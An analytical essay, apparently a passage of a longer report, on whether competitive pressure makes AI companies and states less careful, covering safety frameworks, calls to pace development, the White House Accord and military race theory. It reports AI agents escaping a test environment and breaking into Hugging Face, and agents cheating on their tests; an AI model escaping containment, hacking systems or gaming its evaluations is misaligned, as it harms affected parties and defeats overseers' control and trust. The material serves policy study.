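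A company also has more to lose from a long test when it has close rivals. The leading American developers now overtake each other within weeks, so a company that tested a finished model for six months would probably release it after others had something better. OpenAI had fewer close competitors when it tested GPT-4. The timing is consistent with competition having shortened testing, but a comparison of a few models from one company is weak evidence.

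Some safety reports have also come late. OpenAI published one alongside GPT-4, but it published GPT-4o's in August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, and explained that the first release was experimental. A late report keeps outsiders from checking the results for problems before the public starts using the model. It doesn't prove that testing was rushed, because a company may have finished its tests long before it publishes the results.

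Breaking a safety promise is now more serious because California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI denies.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that it had developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The evidence links this failure to speed more than to competition. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI companies were moving too fast "to do things well" (*They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, 2026). In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and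 Other Equitable Relief*, the state blames a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety. A company might have such a culture because it fears its rivals, or because it wants revenue or believes in its technology. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

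### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition is easier to document as a motive when companies mention it in their safety policies. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

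OpenAI set four conditions for using this clause. It must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a similar model at 5. OpenAI could then drop to 6. If another company released one at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The least careful developer would set the limit for every company whose policy allows this. The condition about overall risk might not prevent it, because a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. Several companies could each make that argument and together add a great deal of risk.

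The clause itself lowered no safeguard, and OpenAI would have to announce any use of it. The same update also moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies, a change with no stated connection to competition. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, treat this change as the main news.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the same reason, describing a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace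 if a careful one paused.

Of the cases here, this one has the clearest evidence of competition as a motive, but the policy concerns competition that Anthropic expects in future. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) says it introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs".

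That post also gives reasons that would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that it is high either. Longer laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish. Some protections Anthropic might need later may also be more than any single company can provide. RAND, for example, calls its highest standard for protecting a model's weights from theft "currently not possible".

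The revision weakened promises about the future, but Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, find that it lowered none of Anthropic's existing protections. Anthropic had committed to strong security against theft by foreign states for more capable models, but now only recommends it to the whole industry. The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version let it lower safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

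Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to a "highly capable" model, one that could replace large teams of top researchers or dramatically speed up their work.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
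| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when one careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. The promise that covers times when Anthropic is ahead may also rarely apply. OpenAI roughly matched Mythos Preview in cyber skills after 16 days, and companies hide their unreleased models, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be hard to get. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision open.

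Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the company's move to weaker promises at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value its new commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

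### When companies held back

Companies have also been cautious in ways that lost them time or sales. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, as described earlier, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might use it. By October, GPT-6 Astra was tied for first place on Epoch's index of general capability, so the delay doesn't seem to have made OpenAI fall behind.

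The delay came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, when politicians and state attorneys general were demanding answers. Anthropic likewise stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing its own break-ins. These decisions may be better evidence of the effect of public scrutiny than of how careful the companies would otherwise have been.

Some safeguards came before any scandal. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections for some of its models, including filters that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it introduces such protections even when it isn't sure whether a model has become dangerous enough to require them.

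Companies can also copy each other's caution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted them. Some have also introduced filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. The filters are better evidence of caution than the frameworks, because a costly safeguard is harder to copy than a policy.

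Outside testing has also grown. British and American government testing bodies have assessed leading models, though some of the tests took place after release. Under its revised policy, Anthropic pays for a yearly outside check on whether it has followed its procedures. The policy requires outside experts to review the company's risk reports only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund compare the arrangement to a company "grading its own homework".

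### Commercial reasons to be careful

A careless release can be expensive. Google lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made a factual error in a demonstration, according to *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023). But the loss may have been so large because the error made Google seem to be falling behind Microsoft. If so, it gave Google a reason to hurry as well as to be careful, and Google released Bard the next month.

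Business customers give developers another reason to be careful, because a company that feeds confidential records into a model wants it to be secure. Mills reports that customers can also switch to open-weight models, which some people consider safer. But the risk of losing customers also pushes developers to improve their products quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, and Mills reports that they face pressure to justify those valuations with continually better models.

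Courts may also punish carelessness. California is suing OpenAI and wants it to give up any profits from the practices at issue. In a separate case over harm to ChatGPT users, the Florida Attorney General blames OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". This is only an allegation, but it shows that plaintiffs can use a company's eagerness to beat its rivals against it in court.

Fear of lawsuits should make developers more careful about ordinary product failures than about catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could remove a 1% chance of disaster by delaying a release, at a cost of $20 billion. If the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $50 billion, so the delay is worth it for society. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it makes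 more money by releasing the model without delay. If the disaster would do $500 billion of damage, the company could pay for all of it, and its expected loss would equal society's.

### Firms that use AI

There is much less evidence about caution among firms that adopt AI than among those that develop it. Technology companies that add AI to existing products fall between the two groups. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) describes Microsoft and Google running into trouble over flaws they already knew about. Microsoft postponed the broad release of Recall, a Windows feature, over privacy and security concerns, and Google reportedly cut back the AI summaries in its search results after complaints. Axios blames a corporate rush, but both companies also sell AI models or have invested in companies that do, so their motives may differ from those of an ordinary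 adopter.

Some ordinary firms have used AI without adequate checks. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. Neither case became known as an example of a firm skipping checks for fear of rivals. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he hadn't realised that it could make up cases, and a firm with no competitors could make the same mistake through similar ignorance.

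When the programmers described earlier doubled their output on company orders, the company did not later reverse a larger share of their code changes, which is some contrary evidence. But a company reverses a change only when someone notices a mistake, and overworked reviewers may notice fewer mistakes.

The experiments that told firms about their rivals' use of AI didn't measure caution, but firms not yet using AI reacted weakly, so panic probably doesn't explain most careless adoption. Inexperience, cost-cutting and employees using AI without telling anyone are at least as plausible. A useful survey would ask firms which checks they skipped and why, then compare firms with many competitors to similar firms with few.

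### What incident counts show

People often cite the rising number of AI incidents as a sign that safeguards are falling behind. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% increase.

The count could rise by that much even if nobody became less careful. Suppose people used AI 25% more in 2025, and each incident was 25% more likely to reach the database because journalists were paying closer attention. The count would then rise from 233 to 364 (233 × 1.25 × 1.25). If use had doubled while reporting stayed the same, 362 incidents would mean about 22% fewer recorded incidents per use.

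The incidents also vary widely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, includes crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring software and leaks of personal data (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). Many of these have nothing to do with a leading developer rushing a model to market. Some incidents involve deliberate misuse, such as fake videos of politicians, which can happen even when a developer has been careful.

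A falling count of incidents would not prove that companies had become more careful, because some failures go unnoticed. OpenAI's staff took weeks to discover that its agents had begun cheating on their tests in 2026. To detect a change in caution, researchers would need to count the same kind of incident each year, know how much people used each company's models, and estimate how many cases went unreported.

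### What a company without rivals would have done

Even a well-documented case can't show how careful the same company would have been without competitors. The closest available comparison is Google before and after ChatGPT. Google had helped to invent the technology behind ChatGPT but had been cautious about releasing such products. Within weeks of ChatGPT's success, it was proposing shorter reviews. Google's staff and principles were largely the same, and the main change was that a competitor had a popular product.

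However, ChatGPT also showed Google how many people wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its mistakes. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into racist replies, which taught companies that an early release could be embarrassing. Google might have relaxed its reviews once it knew that the public had become more forgiving, even if OpenAI had posed no threat to it. As in the experiments on adoption, it is hard to separate the effect of fearing a rival from the effect of learning from it.

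How cautious AI companies appear also depends on which cases become public. A journalist will write about a safety test squeezed into a week, but probably not about one that took as long as planned. Employees who think their company is reckless are more likely to resign and speak out than those who are satisfied. But confidentiality agreements may keep some of the worst decisions secret.

Removing competition would remove one reason to hurry a release, along with some of the reasons to be careful. A company without rivals could test a model for six months without losing customers to a competitor, though it would still have investors waiting for a return and executives eager to see their product succeed. But its customers would have nowhere else to go if the model proved unsafe, and no competitor's better safeguards would make its own look inadequate.

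## What executives and staff say about the pressure to race

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company hurried because of its rivals, but the people who made the decision may know. In 2026 many of them described the pressure publicly, and the heads of several AI companies asked for help resisting it.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of leading AI companies. By 19 September, 1,386 people had signed it. The signatories write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it. They add that society might then need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

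The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, which would presumably include ways to check that each lab keeps to an agreed pace. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature could still sign, so the statement doesn't show that 1,386 people want one today. The signatories may also be more worried than their colleagues who didn't sign.

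The people who say that no company can slow down alone include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Some of them decide how fast their own companies go.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge would matter in a stag hunt, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same. Schulman also wants labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

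### Amodei's two proposals

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

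*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for a law. The table shows the main proposals from both essays.

| Proposal | Who would have to take part | What Anthropic has done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Each leading developer | Begun working with them |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Developers in democracies, with government support | No equivalent |
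| International coordination, including with China | Governments | No equivalent |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research | Each leading developer | Promised to wait 14 days |

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei within a day of the September essay, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Altman backed deliberate pacing and outside scrutiny. But the agreement was limited. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes industry leaders who wanted stronger testing but disagreed about who should do it.

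Several critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In it, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. If the model is right, even the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, while Amodei hoped for one or two years.

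Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the United States isn't that far ahead of China, Lifland thinks this slowdown would probably need an international agreement, and wants to pause AI research while governments negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

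### Would each company slow down if the others did?

The executives and staff both argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground while the danger remains, but that if all companies slowed down together, each could be safer without falling behind. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

If people who argue this way mean what they say, their situation is a stag hunt, though they often call it a prisoner's dilemma. They mainly need assurance that the others will cooperate, and outside evaluators could provide some of it.

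Executives' promises to slow down if their rivals do can't show whether they mean it. Even a company that intended to keep racing would want its rivals to slow down, so it would have reason to make the same promise.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than promises. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei thinks every leading developer should accept. It may be roughly the longest delay Anthropic thinks it can accept alone, although the company calls the wait an experiment and a first step. Häggström (2026) is scathing about the number in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's original proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

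OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Altman postponed the company's sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion in new money from private investors.

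Amodei's account suggests that acting alone does a company less damage than the employees' statement implies. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes others to copy it. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

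If Anthropic made these sacrifices and still became one of the leading developers, it could show at least some restraint without falling behind. But the sacrifices may all have been small compared with a long pause. Amodei also has an interest in believing in the race to the top. He says it works best when the careful company is in the lead, which justifies Anthropic's efforts to get there.

### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

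Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow also argue that calls for a slowdown protect established companies.

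Rules can favour large companies even if nobody designed them to. If a team of outside evaluators costs a developer $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 4% for one that takes in $500 million. A limit on the pace of progress could also protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect, because followers might no longer be allowed to overtake the leader.

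The charge that the leader wants to freeze its lead doesn't explain why the companies trailing it agreed. A more plausible charge is that the leading companies as a group want rules that keep newcomers out, which could benefit all of them. But they would also all agree if the danger were real, so their agreement doesn't show whether the charge is true.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has long supported regulation despite such accusations, and that it took the first step in his plan without waiting for anyone. Evaluators can indeed harm Anthropic by reporting its mistakes. He also says the proposals are aimed at companies building the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to do. This is a weaker answer for a newcomer trying to become one of those companies.

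Lobbying would be a better test than essays of whether a company wants binding limits, because a company that wants them should support a specific bill that would bind it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, says technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

Insiders may exaggerate the danger as well as the difficulty of acting alone. A warning that AI could end the world also advertises the product's power. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes, because companies can get into legal trouble for omitting a serious risk from a prospectus but rarely for including an unlikely one. The calls for a slowdown seem to have been poor advertising, though,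 since AI companies' share prices fell in the days after Amodei's September essay.

Statements about the race are more convincing when the speaker has something to lose by making them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly. Although it was an awkward admission for a company seeking investors, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

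Coxon and Pachocki know how fast their companies are moving, but they know less about how rivals would respond to a slowdown, and the case for acting together depends on that response. An executive also has a reason to overstate how much competition limits the company's choices, because it makes a risky decision look like someone else's fault. Their statements are therefore better evidence of the speed of development than of whether their companies had no choice.

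### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that developers of frontier models should set up:

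1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems are fixed.

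The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six had already adopted several of the practices.

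The Accord's signatories say that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Two months earlier, Amodei and senior staff from four of the six companies had signed a statement saying that competition kept companies from slowing down on their own. The two statements are compatible, but the Accord does nothing about competition. Its auditors check a company's controls and report to that company's board, so rivals don't learn whether the company has sped up. Gan expects such audits to make development safer but not to slow it.

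The signatories disagree with the White House about how much remains to be done. Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the Accord "a start", and so did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026).

Progress since then has mostly been setting deadlines. In early December the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by 31 December, three months after signing. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators before this announcement, but its promise to do so predated the Accord.

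The quality of the audits will depend on who carries them out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

### Executives at firms that use AI

Executives at firms that use AI but don't develop it also report pressure, though they usually worry about their jobs or profits rather than a catastrophe. BCG questioned 2,360 executives for its *AI Radar* survey in 2026, including 640 chief executives, half of whom said their jobs depended on getting AI right.

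A chief executive could give that answer out of fear of a board that has read about AI and wants results, even if the company had no competitors. "Getting AI right" could also mean avoiding an expensive failure, which is a reason to go slowly.

In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value to the company. This is direct testimony that fear of being late makes companies less careful with money, though the question was about technology in general, not just AI. Only 37% of the same executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, so many of them apparently disapprove of haste even though they give in to it.

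IBM and BCG both sell help with AI, so they benefit when executives feel they are behind. The executives they survey also tend to run large companies, which may be why they sound more anxious than respondents from the mostly small firms in the European Central Bank's experiment. Executives may also describe a purchase as a response to competitors because that sounds more strategic than admitting they were curious or that a salesperson persuaded them.

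Buying software too early wastes some money, which is very different from letting it make decisions about customers without supervision. Researchers could ask executives directly about the second kind of haste, for example whether their company had shortened a security review because a competitor had already launched a similar product.

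## Whether countries face an existential competition

Countries rarely lose their independence just because a rival has better technology. For the AI race to threaten a state's survival, the winner would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to dominate every rival. Researchers disagree about whether AI could provide one. Even if no state ever gains such an advantage, states might fight because they believe one is coming.

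### The case that months could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in 2024 in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has three steps:

1. *Automated research.* A country builds AI that can do AI research and uses it to create superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Billions of copies then work as scientists and engineers, and military technology advances by a century in less than a decade.
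2. *Military superiority.* The leader's forces outclass its rival's as thoroughly as the American-led coalition outclassed Iraq in 1991, when it had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.
3. *Disarming the rival.* Better sensors locate the rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones sabotage them, and missile defences stop whatever is left.

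Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could produce military superiority comparable to the US-led coalition's in the Gulf War. He adds that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself quickly enough.

The two claims require very different rates of progress. A century of progress in ten years is ten times the normal rate. At that rate, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War, but a three-month lead equals only two and a half years. For a three-month lead to equal 20 years, research would have to run at 80 times its normal rate.

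Aschenbrenner answers that the leader may not need new weapons, because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them. The claim about months therefore depends heavily on cyberattack, where leads have been short so far. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks, and open-weight Chinese models came close within about half a year. But none of these models was anywhere near able to disable an army, so these short leads are little evidence of what a superintelligence could do with the same head start.

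### From ideas to armies

Automated research speeds up progress only if a shortage of ideas is holding it back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The respondents are experts in AI, but not necessarily in manufacturing or military matters.

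The political scientist James Fearon is more doubtful in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. An AI might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, train the troops and settle thousands of disputes about who does what. The 1991 Gulf War coalition had better weapons already in the field and soldiers who knew how to use them, an advantage that a state with only designs would lack.

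Robots could do much of this work, as Aschenbrenner expects. But he thinks the resulting industrial boom could take up to a decade to leave rivals far behind, which would give those rivals years to respond.

The leader also has to keep its methods secret. In 2024, Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. A stolen model would end the lead at once, and a less cautious thief might then pull ahead.

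Even then, better technology doesn't necessarily help an attacker. Fearon guesses that AI would favour defence on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground while increasingly accurate weapons target them. The one important exception he allows is that a state that could find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications might gain a great deal, at least briefly.

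### Disarming a nuclear power

China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities, so neither could gain a decisive advantage over the other without removing that threat. Fearon cites North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it unsafe to invade even though it has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. He concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another.

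A disarming attack has to destroy almost all of a country's nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has 100 of them in separate places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each weapon. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, so it would have to rely on calculated odds that it couldn't check.

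This arithmetic assumes that an attacker must disable each weapon separately. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable them all at once, and if it worked, it would be a much better way to carry out a disarming strike. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems from outside networks and use codes printed on paper. They can also add decoys, or hide weapons at sea. If missile defences became perfect, a state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

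Fearon's argument is persuasive about the kinds of attack people can now describe. It is weaker against a superintelligence that invents a new kind, and he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, but a country still can't plan against an unlimited list of imaginary weapons.

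Countermeasures have dangers of their own. A weaker nuclear state that fears a disarming strike might let computers decide when to launch, as the Soviet Union did in part with its "dead hand" system. Smuggled bombs would be harder to guard than missiles in silos. Even a failed attempt to gain a decisive advantage could make nuclear war more likely.

### Why a closing window is dangerous

War wastes lives and money, so two states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they may fail to, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and neither wants a war. If one state is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise not to use that strength later.

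Suppose two states, A and B, will share 10 units of wealth, one unit in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes all the remaining wealth. A has a 50% chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 5 units to A, minus the cost of the war. But B is about to acquire a far better AI, which would reduce A's chance of winning to 10% from the next period on.

If A waits, B can give it all of the first unit. After that, B only has to offer A what A could get by fighting, which is at most 10% of the remaining 9 units, or 0.9. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 units to A, and A will attack even if it loses 3 units in the war. B would promise A half of everything to prevent this. A would accept if it could trust the promise, but nothing forces B to keep it once B is strong.

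The size of the shift matters a great deal.

| A's chance of winning from the next period | Most that A can expect from waiting | Cost of war above which A prefers to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5.05 | None |
| 30% | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.1 |

A slow decline is harmless because B can compensate A with concessions today, but a sudden decline is dangerous, and a self-improving AI might cause one. Either country could be A, since China could fear an American breakthrough and the United States could fear losing its lead to China.

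Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, doubts that shifts in power are often large enough to cause conflict, because a state that is falling behind can spend more on weapons. The strongest statistical evidence for the theory also comes from American state politics, a very different setting, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse.

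Nuclear weapons weaken the commitment problem in two ways. If Fearon is right, a state that can still destroy its rival's cities keeps most of its bargaining power after falling behind in AI. Attacking early would probably also do the attacker far more harm than any settlement could. A preventive war between China and the United States is therefore much less likely than the example suggests, unless one of them believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail.

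B could also reduce the danger by giving A something now that B can't take back. Powell mentions foreign aid and access to credit as ways of making larger offers today. With AI, the equivalent might be a shipment of chips or a copy of a model. But these would also help A compete, so B would offer them only if it preferred a narrower lead to the risk of war.

### Can rivals see it coming?

In Powell's example, A knows that B is about to become stronger, and B can't prevent it. But a state can choose whether to build a weapon. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that peace holds if everyone can see that decision, because B knows that A would attack before the weapon was ready and so doesn't start building it.

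If B can build a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished, A may attack without conclusive evidence that B is building one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

Nuclear programmes are fairly easy to watch because, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out, they can take many years to produce a weapon. AI is harder to watch because satellites can photograph a large data centre but not the algorithm running inside it. A cluster of chips could also be switched within a day from answering customers' questions to automating research. AI companies already use new models for weeks before announcing them, and a government could hide one for longer.

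Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests tracking how countries use computing power. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and each chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could check how a country had used most of its capacity and look for any that was unaccounted for. This would work less well if better algorithms eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

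Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how close anyone else is. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten that period. Brundage replies that fast races make companies and governments cut corners. Kreps's proposal is also weak because speed and transparency rarely go together, since a state that expects to gain from being first has a strong incentive to hide its progress. Transparency without the extra speed would provide most of the benefit she describes.

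### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. No state would make the attempt because each would expect this response.

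This is close to Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case, and it also requires the rival to notice the project in time. If a lead of three months can be decisive, spies have three months to discover what is happening, convince their government and disable the project. They must also be able to tell a bid for dominance from a company training a better chatbot, or they may attack the company by mistake.

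The threat must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Cyberattacks would be less dangerous than bombs, but they might only delay a project that keeps copies of its work elsewhere.

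Sabotage may also become routine instead of a threat held in reserve. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. Both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the basic game sabotage is each country's better choice whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a first strike makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as AI escaping human control.

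### When two countries would hold back

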